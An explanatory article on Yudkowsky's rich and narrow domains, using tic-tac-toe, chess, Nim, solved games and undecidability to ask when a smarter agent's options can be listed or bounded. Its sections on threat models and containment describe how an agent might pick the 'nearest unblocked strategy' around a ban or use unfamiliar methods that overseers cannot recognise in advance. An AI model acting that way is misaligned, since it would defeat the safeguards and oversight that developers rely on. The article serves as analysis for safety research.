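# Rich and Narrow Domains: When the Options of a Smarter Agent Can Be Listed

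## What it means to list an agent's options

In writing on AI safety, a *narrow domain* is a setting in which people can search through all the good strategies or firmly bound what any strategy achieves. A *rich domain* is too large and irregular for such a search, and people do not know enough about how it works to easily bound what is achievable. Tic-tac-toe is the usual example of a narrow domain, and geopolitics is a common example of a rich one. The terms come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI safety, but the question of when one party can list in advance everything a more capable party might do also arises outside AI.

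### Tic-tac-toe as a domain

In tic-tac-toe, two players, X and O, take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid, with X going first. The first player to fill a row, column or diagonal wins, and a full board without such a line is a draw. The game is a *domain*, the setting in which an agent acts, with its possible situations, actions, rules and outcomes.

Two games can look different and still offer the same options. Norman Do's *How to Win at Tic-Tac-Toe* (2005) describes a game in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, using each number once, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The nine numbers can be arranged in a grid so that the winning triples are exactly the eight lines of tic-tac-toe, so a complete analysis of tic-tac-toe also covers this game.

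An *option* is an action, or a course of action, that an agent could take in a domain. On an empty tic-tac-toe board, X's options include nine single moves and plans such as "take a corner, then the opposite corner if O leaves it free". A *strategy* is a complete rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it may meet. The xkcd comic *Complete map of optimal Tic-Tac-Toe moves* draws a strategy for each player. The reader plays where the largest red symbol stands, zooms in on the region where the opponent answered, and repeats. An *outcome* is how things turn out, which in tic-tac-toe is a win for X, a win for O or a draw.

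One agent is *smarter* than another in a domain if it is better at finding strategies that reach its goals. *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer from AISafety.info, likewise treats intelligence as the capacity to choose actions that achieve one's goals. This definition doesn't require consciousness or broad knowledge, so a program can be as smart as possible at tic-tac-toe and useless at everything else.

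### Moves and positions, then strategies

The length of a list of "everything the opponent can do" depends on what it contains. A list of tic-tac-toe positions has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, because each of the nine squares is blank or holds an X or an O. Victor Allis, in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994), cuts this to 6,046 by requiring that X has made as many marks as O or one more. Removing boards where play continued after the game was over leaves 5,478 positions that players can reach.

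Many of these boards are rotations or mirror images of one another. Cox, in *Number of legal tic-tac-toe (or noughts and crosses) positions after n plays*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, counts the boards that remain when such copies are removed. The counts after zero through nine moves are 1, 3, 12, 38, 108, 174, 204, 153, 57 and 15, which add up to 765.

There are more whole games than positions, because players can reach the same board by different orders of play. Nine squares can be filled in 9! = 362,880 orders, but a game stops when somebody wins, which leaves 255,168 different games. Do gives this figure, as does Ferry (2001) in *Number of complete games of n X n tic-tac-toe*. *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe*, a post on Jesper Juul's website, divides the games into 131,184 wins for the first player, 77,904 wins for the second and 46,080 draws. The games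 end on only 958 different boards, all listed in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* dataset.

So far a computer can print the list in a moment. Strategies are another matter. Suppose that X plans just two moves. X has nine choices for the opening, O then has eight possible replies, and the plan must hold an answer to each of those replies, with seven squares free every time. The number of such plans is

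9 × 7⁸ = 51,883,209,

about two hundred times the number of complete games, although none of these plans reaches beyond the third mark on the board. If X plans a third move too, and may take the order of O's marks into account, the number becomes 9 × (7 × 5⁶)⁸, or roughly 1.8 × 10⁴¹. The cause of this growth is simple. When O has eight replies, the games that follow from them add up, whereas a plan needs an answer to every reply at once, and so the choices multiply.

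Someone who claims to have considered everything an opponent could do may therefore mean all the possible moves, which make a short list, or all the possible strategies, which are too many to list even for a children's game.

### Bounding the outcome

O can learn that none of those 10⁴¹ plans wins by force without having to check them one by one. O can use *backward induction*, which starts from finished games, where the result is plain, and works back to earlier positions. In the position below, digits mark the free squares and it is X's turn.

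```
X  O  3
4  O  6
O  X  X
```

X has three moves, and after each of them O has two replies.

| X plays | If O replies well | If O replies badly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | O takes 6: draw | O takes 4: X wins on the right-hand column |
| 4 | O takes 3: O wins on the diagonal | O takes 6: draw |
| 6 | O takes 3: O wins on the diagonal | O takes 4: X wins on the right-hand column |

O will choose from the middle column, so X's best option is square 3, which leads to a draw. The position is therefore worth a draw, and an analyst can label it "draw" and ignore the moves that follow. One move earlier, if O had played anywhere but the lower left corner, X would have completed the bottom row. Marking the corner leads to a draw, so the earlier position is also worth a draw.

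In general, a position takes the best label, for the player whose turn it is, among the positions one move later. Do describes the same process as pruning a tree by removing the moves where a player passes up an immediate win, then the branches where a player fails to block one, and continuing back to the root. This process labels the empty board a "draw".

This takes one label for each of 5,478 positions, and the labels cover every strategy X could follow, because a strategy can only choose among moves that already have labels. As long as the label is a draw or better for O, O can answer any move X makes with one that keeps it so, however intelligent X is. Yudkowsky and others drew this consequence on Arbital, an online reference work with many articles on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Arbital's *Superintelligent* says that even an agent at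 least as good as the best humans in every domain could not beat a human at logical tic-tac-toe, meaning the game as pure rules, without the players or the room they sit in. People learn to play it perfectly with a little practice, so optimal play is not superhuman, as Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* points out.

The guarantee depends on O using it. Of the 255,168 possible games, only 3,584 remain a theoretical draw after every move, according to Ferry's (2001) *Number of complete "rational" games of n X n tic-tac-toe*; in all the others, somebody makes a mistake. Skill still helps against fallible opponents. In *Scientific American*'s *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe*, Martin Gardner observed that a machine may win more often with reckless play than with safe play, and that a true master would study which errors each opponent tends to make. Backward induction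 limits what X can force, but X can still do better against an O who has not worked out the correct replies.

A bound does not always require a search. On a five-by-five board, where a player needs five in a row, the number of complete games exceeds 10²⁵ by Ferry's count. Yet Do proves in a few lines, without examining any games, that O can always draw. He sets the centre aside and divides the other 24 squares into twelve pairs, so that each of the twelve winning lines contains its own pair. Whenever X marks one square of a pair, O marks the other, so X never completes a line. The proof fails on the three-by-three board, where eight lines would need sixteen squares and there are only nine. A domain can therefore be far too big for anyone to list and still have an outcome that anyone can bound, which is the main reason to treat listing and bounding as separate tasks.

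### Predicting a better player

In chess, nobody has a full set of labels, and a stronger player regularly makes moves that a weaker one did not expect. Similarly, an author cannot work out what a character much smarter than the author would do. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying that neither Vinge nor anybody else could write it.

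Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* turns this into an argument about Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not have foreseen all its moves.

A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* correctly objects that a person with enough paper and patience could work out Deep Blue's exact moves by hand. The article restricts its claim to prediction without machine aid. But a person doing this would be carrying out the program's own calculations, very slowly. The weaker player has no way to predict the moves with less work than it takes to calculate them.

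The principle also does not apply where perfect play is within reach, as in tic-tac-toe. A perfect player's next move may still be uncertain there, since all nine opening squares preserve the draw, but O does not need to guess which one X will pick.

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would steer towards winning positions, and the better it played, the more confident they could be that it would reach one. Arbital illustrates the difference between predicting moves and predicting the result with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. At each turn, a spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, such as 5% each if there are twenty and the spectator has no idea which it will choose. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about each program's next move, but anyone sensible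 would rather play against RandomBlue. An unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue is bad news for its opponent, because Deep Blue must have rated it above every alternative, including the move the spectator thought best.

A system can surprise people without being smarter than they are overall. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* allows for a program that is less competent than people overall but surprises them by searching a region of possibilities they find hard to handle. This makes trouble slightly harder to foresee, since overseers can't assume that only a smarter system will do something they hadn't thought of.

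### Lists of dangers

A *threat model* is a statement of who or what might cause harm, by which routes and with which means, where a *route* is a sequence of steps that leads to a given outcome. AI developers need some form of threat model whenever they decide in advance which dangers will trigger a safeguard. A developer might resolve, for instance, to restrict access to any system that can give serious help with a biological weapon, or that can break into well-defended computers. Such a policy lets people test for the named dangers and agree on a response before anyone is under pressure to release a product. But the policy relies on a list, so if a system can reach a harmful outcome by a route that its developers never considered, no test will cover that route and no safeguard will start.

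The makers of a chess program can be sure it will win without knowing its moves, and they welcome that. Vinge's point becomes uncomfortable when a system is pursuing the wrong goal, because its developer grows more confident that it will succeed while knowing less about how.

Lengthening the list may help less than expected. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes an agent that selects, from the actions it can find, whichever makes its goal most likely. If that action is forbidden, the agent selects the best of those that remain, which may well be a close neighbour that differs enough to escape the wording of the ban. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. The argument is theoretical, and it applies only where there are unlisted neighbours to find. Logical tic-tac-toe has none, because every move left to X is already labelled. In other domains, a developer has to show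 either that the list covers every route within a stated model of the system and its surroundings, or that some bound holds for the unlisted routes, as O's pairs on the five-by-five board hold against plans that O has never imagined.

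## Yudkowsky's two conditions for a rich domain

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that it meets both of these conditions:

1. The *search condition*: the space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to find all the best ones by searching.
2. The *bound condition*: what we know about how the domain works does not let us easily place absolute limits on what can happen, or on which goals an agent could reach.

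Yudkowsky wrote the definition for Arbital. The site's article index, *By Editor*, also lists him as the author of the entries on logical games and strong cognitive uncontainability, which he uses alongside the definition. The words "to the extent that" make richness a matter of degree. The definition doesn't depend on the agent whose options are in question, so geopolitics is equally rich whether that agent is foolish or brilliant.

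A large space can still be easy to search if it is regular. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of a million, and whoever takes the last match wins. There are too many possible games to list, but the second player can always win without searching through them, by leaving a multiple of four matches after each of their turns. Nobody knows such a rule for chess, where moving one pawn by one square can turn a won position into a lost one.

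In *What is Vinge's principle?*, AISafety.info offers the continued discovery of better strategies as a practical sign that a domain is rich. If people found a better strategy last year, they had not found all the best ones the year before. But if nobody has found a better one for decades, people may have exhausted the domain, as they have tic-tac-toe, or they may have missed something that a smarter player would find.

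Arbital also has a different account of richness, in which a problem is rich if extra computing power keeps improving the best solution so far. A problem with one good answer hidden among worthless ones is not rich by this account, because a near miss is worth nothing and gives no hint of where to look next. Guessing a random 128-bit key is an example, as long as guessing is the only way to get it. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second for a hundred years would cover about one part in 10¹⁷ of the 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so a brilliant guesser would do hardly better than a stupid one. Yet the problem is rich by the two-part definition, because nobody can search all the keys and no law rules out a lucky first guess. The two accounts disagree because the first depends on how much an agent gains from being smarter, and the two-part definition depends on what we can know in advance.

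An absolute bound is hard to get because it has to follow from how the domain works. For example, if nobody has ever broken into a certain vault, that does not show that nobody can. The pairing of squares on the five-by-five board does give an absolute bound.

### Four combinations

The two conditions give four combinations.

| | We can easily bound the outcome | We cannot easily bound the outcome |
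|---|---|---|
| **We can search the strategies** | Logical tic-tac-toe | An unfamiliar machine with two buttons, if "search" only means "list" |
| **We cannot search the strategies** | Logical chess, if the worry is harm away from the board | Geopolitics |

The machine with two buttons is an awkward example of a domain that can be searched but not bounded, and a better one is hard to find. Someone who has found all the best strategies for reaching a goal also knows how close anyone can get to it, which is a bound. A domain can therefore be searched but not bounded only if "search" just means listing the options. The machine has two buttons and a few orders in which to press them, but nobody knows what they will do. A program that can answer only yes or no raises a similar difficulty, because its outputs are easy to list but people's reactions to them are not.

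### "And" or "or"

Yudkowsky requires both conditions, so geopolitics is the only rich domain in the table. *What is Vinge's principle?* requires only one, using chess as the example for the search condition and geopolitics for the bound condition. Under that definition, every domain in the table except logical tic-tac-toe is rich.

Whether logical chess counts as rich depends on whether "and" or "or" joins the two conditions. *Logical game* describes a universe consisting only of a chessboard and two players, with the rules of chess as its unalterable laws of physics. Nobody can search all the strategies in this universe, but anyone can list the possible outcomes, which are a win for White, a win for Black and a draw. A player cannot bribe an opponent, because the rules allow only chess moves. Yudkowsky counts real-world chess as rich and logical chess as not rich, which fits "and" but contradicts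 "or".

Even with "and", this verdict needs a further assumption about which outcome we are asking about. If it is a win for White, logical chess meets both conditions and is rich, because we know the three possible results but not which of them White can force. Nobody has proved that Black can always hold a draw. The rules do immediately exclude harm to someone away from the board, if that is the concern.

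Yudkowsky refers to bounds on "some event" or "some goal of interest" without specifying which event or goal. If one goal that we cannot bound were enough to make a domain rich, chess would be rich. If we had to be unable to bound any goal, no domain would be rich, because even in geopolitics we can be confident that no army will travel faster than light. The bound condition therefore gives a clear answer only when someone has named the outcome they are worried about. Yudkowsky may have noticed some of this difficulty, since he uses logical tic-tac-toe, not logical chess, as his example of an indisputably narrow domain.

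The two wordings suit different purposes. AISafety.info explains why a weaker player cannot predict a stronger player's moves. The search condition is enough for that, and chess has to count as rich or the principle would not apply to Deep Blue. Someone trying to prevent harm needs to know what a system can bring about, but does not need to predict its moves if a bound covers all of them. The wording with "and" is therefore more useful for judging a list of threats, although under it a domain may count as narrow even when no observer will understand the agent's moves.

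### From logical tic-tac-toe to the real world

In rough notes on the definition, Yudkowsky arranged seven domains along a spectrum: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet and the real world.

Go has vastly more positions than tic-tac-toe, so ordering domains by size would not put logical go below any kind of tic-tac-toe. But real-world tic-tac-toe includes a human opponent, whom a player could distract or pay to lose, and the rules of the game don't limit what could happen as a result. Yudkowsky evidently gives more weight to losing a bound than to a larger search, which again fits joining the two conditions with "and".

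The notes are an unfinished sketch, with reminders of examples still to be written, and Yudkowsky does not explain why he ranks each item where he does. For instance, he puts the human brain below the Internet, although people's brains are part of what makes the Internet hard to predict. He advises designers to be slow to call a domain narrow and to flag every point where their argument for an agent's safety relies on the domain being narrow, because a smarter agent might exploit the tiniest gap in that argument. He also says in Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* that very few settings outside formal games are safe exceptions.

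"The real world" at the end of the spectrum means a domain where anything that works is an option. Arbital's *Real-world domain* distinguishes this from a merely realistic task, such as driving a robotic car. Deer wander onto the road, tyres burst and sensors make errors, but an ordinary robotic driver deals with all of this by steering, accelerating and braking. If the driver instead ran a hedge fund and used the profits to hire a human to drive, it would be acting in the real-world domain. An agent in a messy setting can thus have only a few kinds of action, although the consequences of steering on a busy road may still be hard to bound.

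### Cognitive uncontainability

Richness is a property of domains. Yudkowsky calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if we cannot effectively imagine or search its options there. In a 2015 Arbital article, he gives the example of a novice playing against a powerful chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. The program is uncontainable in chess but easy to contain in the wider world, because it cannot use what the wider world offers.

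According to Arbital, superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies uncontainability, because of Vinge's principle. But uncontainability does not imply that the domain is rich if a rich domain must meet both of Yudkowsky's conditions. Logical chess would then not be rich, yet the novice still cannot contain the program there.

An agent is *strongly uncontainable* if it uses facts unknown to us, so that we would not recognise its strategy as effective even if we saw it. Yudkowsky imagines asking a person from the 10th century how people in the 20th might cool a house. This person understands the problem and may have clever ideas, such as building where the weather is cooler or leading a stream through the living room, but will not think of an air conditioner. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats up, and releases that heat outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes cold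 enough to absorb heat indoors. The 10th-century person does not know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a motor, and so would not recognise the machine as a cooling device even from an exact blueprint.

The observer would change their mind if someone switched the machine on or explained the physics. Strong uncontainability is therefore mainly a problem for approval in advance. An overseer who checks an agent's plan for harmful steps can trace only causes and effects the overseer knows about.

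Yudkowsky also asks whether a machine might use methods that people could not understand even after seeing them work, as a chimpanzee cannot understand an air conditioner. The 10th-century observer lacks facts and could learn them, but no explanation would help the chimpanzee. Yudkowsky leaves open whether there is any useful subject that humans are similarly unable to understand.

Strong uncontainability cannot arise in a logical game between people who know the rules. A novice may not see why a grandmaster's move wins, but knows every fact needed to work it out and lacks only the skill or time. Arbital points out that where we do not know all the rules, we may also be unable to set a low upper limit on an agent's success. This connects strong uncontainability to the bound condition, whereas the novice's trouble with the chess program comes from the search condition.

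### Can known laws limit a smarter agent?

Yudkowsky expects strong uncontainability partly because people know so little about some domains. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and much of how it works is unknown. Past discoveries of new ways to exploit it were often very surprising, so he expects a smarter agent to find more. He also argues that people in the 10th century could not have known the limits of what people in the 20th century would build, even though both belonged to the same species. He sees no reason to assume that ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

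Chemistry is a domain that people know very well. Chemists have observed its rules with great precision and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules. Yudkowsky gives this as a reason to believe that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons but leave nuclei unchanged. This limit applies to every possible recipe, so nobody has to search through them.

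Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, generalise this reasoning. They consider an agent with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that must still obey the laws of physics, and observe that any limit on this agent also applies to every less intelligent one. Deriving a limit from physics therefore does not require guessing how smart an AI system will become.

Yudkowsky mentions a weaker argument from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in a universe with so many places where they might have arisen. The absence of alien visitors would be even harder to explain if undiscovered physics let agents travel faster than light to places they had never visited. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that no agent can do this, however smart it is.

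The argument from history is a good warning against overconfidence, but science has ruled out some methods as well as discovering new ones. Medieval alchemists hoped to make gold from base metals, so people then could overestimate what was possible as well as underestimate it. Modern chemistry explains why the alchemists failed, which provides better grounds for setting limits than a long run of failures would.

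The chemical bound, though, rules out only chemical ways of getting gold. An agent with a particle accelerator can change atomic nuclei, and an agent that only wants to have gold can buy some. A safety argument based on physical law must therefore also show that the agent has no other way to get the same result. Nobody knows a law of psychology as firm as the one about lead and gold, so strong uncontainability is a much more serious worry for an agent that talks to people than for one that can only mix reagents in a flask.

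### Rich for one observer, narrow for another

Because the definition is relative to our own intelligence, a domain can become narrow as people learn. Tic-tac-toe is rich for a child who has just learned the rules and keeps falling into an older sibling's traps, but it is narrow for the sibling. After some practice it becomes narrow for the child too. In principle a player could make chess narrow by memorising every possible game, but according to AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?* this is wildly infeasible.

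The phrase "our own intelligence" leaves it unclear whether people may use tools. Somebody who has never thought about tic-tac-toe could play it perfectly with a computer that stores the label of every position, and the game is narrow for the player and computer together. But the player then has to trust that the labels are correct. Relying on another person's expertise requires the same trust. A domain may be narrow for a specialist but rich for the official who has to approve a system and cannot check the specialist's work.

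Learning can also show that a domain was never narrow. A 10th-century builder might have confidently listed shade, wind and water as the only ways to cool a house. The builder would have been wrong to call the domain narrow, because nothing they knew about heat ruled out other ways. The list included only the methods the builder knew, so rereading it would not have revealed that any were missing.

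## Games with known rules

The 10th-century builder could not have listed the air conditioner because he did not know the physics behind it. Players of a logical game, however, know every rule that affects the result and only have to work out the consequences. People have done this for some games, by computer or by a short argument. But some very simple rules have consequences that no general method can work out.

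### Three levels of solution

The *value* of a game is the result it reaches if both players play perfectly. Game researchers distinguish three levels of solution:

- In an *ultra-weakly solved* game, someone has proved the value of the starting position, but perhaps nobody knows how to play to achieve it.
- In a *weakly solved* game, there is also a usable strategy for each player that secures at least this value from the start.
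- In a *strongly solved* game, people or their computers can find the value and a best move for every position that players can reach.

Tic-tac-toe is strongly solved, but Hex on large boards is only ultra-weakly solved. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. When the board is full, exactly one player has connected their sides, so there are no draws.

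Suppose the second player in Hex had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if the first stone were not there. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, so the first player would always win too, which is a contradiction. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy, but Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) note in *Checkers Is Solved* that nobody knows what it is for large boards. The proof therefore doesn't help an actual first player against a clever opponent.

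### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. A team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta began work on the game in 1989. Their computers worked backwards from the end of the game to find the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the opening for lines of play that led into this database.

The forward search could skip most of the game's positions. To prove that a player can hold a draw, a program has to examine every move by the opponent, but it needs only one adequate reply to each. Ignoring the other replies is called *alpha–beta pruning*. If every position offers eight moves, looking twenty moves ahead means examining about 10¹⁸ positions, but with ideal pruning only about 10⁹, the square root of that number. The forward search took roughly 10¹⁴ steps, so the two searches together covered less than a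 millionth of the game's positions.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw. Their program, playing either side, can get at least a draw from the starting position against any opponent. This is a weak solution, so the proof does not necessarily show how to win if the opponent blunders. A strong solution would need a value for each of the 5 × 10²⁰ positions, which was far more than the team could store. But a weak solution is enough for someone who only wants to avoid losing, because it covers every strategy the opponent could follow, even though it lists hardly any of them.

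Schaeffer told the reporter Kenneth Chang that this was a computational proof and certainly not a formal mathematical one. Nobody can read through it, so confidence in the result depends on the team's checks for software and data errors and on others who independently verified parts of the calculation.

Othello is larger, with about 10²⁸ positions. Players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. Takizawa (2023) announced in *Othello is Solved* that perfect play leads to a draw. He first listed the 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting rotations and mirror images once, and estimated the value of each. He then chose 2,587 of them that would together prove the draw if his predictions about them were correct. To confirm these predictions, he used computers to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, searching about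 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all.

This is also a weak solution, and Takizawa concedes that it only just qualifies. His program looks up its moves until 36 squares are empty and then calculates the rest, which can take a lot of computing. *Othello. Solved* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reported the result but cautioned that nobody had yet refereed or independently verified it. Takizawa published his code and raw results so that others could repeat the work.

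In the 2023 paper, Takizawa also proposed a level between weak and strong, which he defined formally in *Semi-Strongly Solved* (2024). A game is semi-strongly solved if the solution covers every position that can arise when at least one player plays perfectly, which leaves out only positions that require mistakes by both players. He semi-strongly solved six-by-six Othello, but when he tried to list all the reachable positions on the same board, he ran out of storage after more than four trillion.

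### Poker

Poker players, unlike checkers and Othello players, can't see everything in the game, and their cards depend on luck. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) studied a two-player version with fixed bet sizes in *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved*. This version has about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ possible states and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ situations in which a player must decide what to do, before counting equivalent hands together.

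A good poker player must be unpredictable. Someone who never bluffs reveals a strong hand by betting, so a perfect strategy bluffs some of the time and sets a probability for each action. Bowling and colleagues found such probabilities by having a program play against itself. For each situation, the program kept a running total of how much better each action would have done than its actual play, then chose the actions with the highest totals more often. Over many rounds, this process approaches a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on.

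The team then calculated the best counter-strategy to the resulting strategy. Averaged over both seats, it would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand) per hand. A person could play against the team's strategy for a lifetime without being able to tell it from a perfect one, so the team called the game "essentially" weakly solved.

The bound applies to any opponent, including one that knows the program's strategy. However, it only limits average winnings, so an opponent with good cards can still win any particular hand. That is good enough for a poker player who plays thousands of hands, but not for someone who needs to prevent a disaster from happening even once.

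### When regularity replaces a search

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, and John Tromp counted about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. Neither game is solved, but their size alone does not explain why. A Hex board with 361 cells, one for each point on a Go board, allows up to 3³⁶¹ ≈ 10¹⁷² arrangements of stones, yet we know which player can force a win.

Nim is an even clearer case because people know how to win it as well. Two players face several piles of matches. On each turn, a player removes as many matches as they like from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. To find the right move, write the size of each pile in binary, as a sum of 4s, 2s and 1s, and count the 1s in each column. Take piles of 3, 4 and 5:

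| | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pile of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pile of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A position is balanced if every column contains an even number of 1s. Here the middle column has an odd number, so the player to move can win by balancing the position. Taking two matches from the pile of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, which is balanced.

The opponent now has to change exactly one pile. This changes at least one of the pile's binary digits, which makes that digit's column odd. The first player can always restore the balance by choosing a pile with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping that pile's digit in every odd column. The leftmost change turns a 1 into a 0, so the pile gets smaller and the move is legal. The empty table is balanced, so only the player who keeps restoring the balance can take the last match.

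This works for any number of piles of any size. Five piles of up to a billion matches have about 10⁴⁵ positions, in the middle of the range for chess. Yet anyone can find a perfect move with pencil and paper, because the size of each pile can be written in only thirty binary digits. Nim is therefore strongly solved, although nobody has listed its positions.

A regularity can also rule out an outcome entirely. For example, if two opposite corners are removed from an eight-by-eight chessboard, nobody, however ingenious, can cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. The colours of the board prove this without a computer having to try the possible arrangements. Every domino covers one dark square and one light one, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and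 30 of the other.

The colour count can only prove that a tiling is impossible. Removing the two squares next to a dark corner, along with two dark squares elsewhere, leaves 30 squares of each colour, but there is still no tiling because no domino can cover the isolated corner.

Nim and the domino board are narrow because someone noticed a pattern in them. People have looked for a similar shortcut in chess for centuries without finding one. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that if chess is extended to boards of every size, the time needed to find perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. So no calculation as quick as Nim's can work on all these boards, but the proof does not rule out a shortcut for the ordinary eight-by-eight board.

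### Simple rules that can run any computation

The British mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. All other cells are dead at the next step. Nobody makes any moves after the starting pattern is set.

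These rules are enough to build a computer. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Larger patterns called guns produce gliders at regular intervals. A stream of gliders can carry a signal, where a glider stands for 1 and a gap for 0. To swap the 1s and 0s, a builder aims a gun's unbroken stream across the signal, timed so that gliders destroy each other when they meet. Each 1 in the signal then removes a glider from the gun's stream, and each 0 lets one through. Other collisions combine two signals, and gliders can push a small block of cells back and forth so that its position stores a number. A builder can assemble these parts into a machine that runs any program.

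"Any program" here means any calculation that a *Turing machine* can carry out. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of instructions to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Computer scientists generally accept that Turing machines can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. A system that can imitate every Turing machine is *universal*, or Turing complete. The Game of Life is universal, and so are ordinary programming languages if we ignore memory limits.

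Universality makes some questions impossible to answer in general. One is the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always do this correctly. If someone had a perfect predictor, they could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the predictor to check whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If the prediction is that it stops, the contrary program runs forever; otherwise, the contrary program stops. When given its own text, the contrary program would therefore do the opposite of what the predictor predicted, so the prediction would be wrong.

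A problem like this, which no single procedure can solve correctly in every case, is called *undecidable*. Another undecidable problem is whether a starting pattern in the Game of Life will ever die out completely. A pattern that is still going after a billion steps may die on the next one or never.

The same difficulty arises in a game that people actually play. *Magic: The Gathering* is a trading card game in which many cards add rules of their own. *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) shows how to set up a Turing machine within a game, using tournament-legal decks. A row of creatures serves as the tape. Each creature's type stands for a symbol, and its strength records its distance from the point where the machine is reading. When the creature at that point dies, cards with altered wording replace it with one of another type, which writes a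 new symbol. The machine needs only two internal states and eighteen symbols. *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) builds on it.

Churchill and colleagues arranged the game so that the first player wins if and only if the machine halts. Every move from then on is forced, so each player has only one option at every turn. Yet no procedure can work out the winner of every such game. People can list the options in this domain but not bound the outcome. It is a better example of this than the machine with two buttons, because the players know all the rules. Such games are not especially rare. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) makes a similar claim about another trading card game.

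In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what a program does. *Rice's theorem* covers any property of a program's input-output behavior that some programs have and others don't, such as "accepts exactly one password". For any such property, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not apply to properties of how a program is built. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) gives the example of having a certain number of internal states, which anyone can check by counting.

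### The argument that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply these results to AI. A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They argue as follows:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on data D about the state of the world, and acts on the result. R can imitate any Turing machine, and D can include any input to one.
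2. The language in which R is written has at least one operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. To contain the machine is to stop it whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise. This requires a test, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always gives the right answer.
4. For any Turing machine T and input I, someone can write a program that first runs T on I and then performs HarmHumans(). T is isolated from the outside world and harms nobody while it runs, so this program harms people if and only if T halts.
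5. By applying Harm to this program, one could find out whether T halts. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the test cannot exist.

The Max Planck Society announced the paper under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The headline goes much further than the proof, which shows, if we grant its premises, that no single test can correctly sort every program into harmful and harmless. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is easy to predict, even though no method predicts all programs. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem, even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

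An example from Alfonseca and colleagues supports this reply. Among Turing machines with two symbols and a given number of states, a *busy beaver* is one that writes as many marks as possible on a blank tape before it stops. No procedure can identify the busy beavers for every number of states. When the paper appeared in 2021, nobody had settled the five-state case, and about 40 machines seemed to run forever but had not been proved to do so. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed the case with a computer-checked proof. The problem remains undecidable in general, but only finitely many machines have five states, and people dealt with them all.

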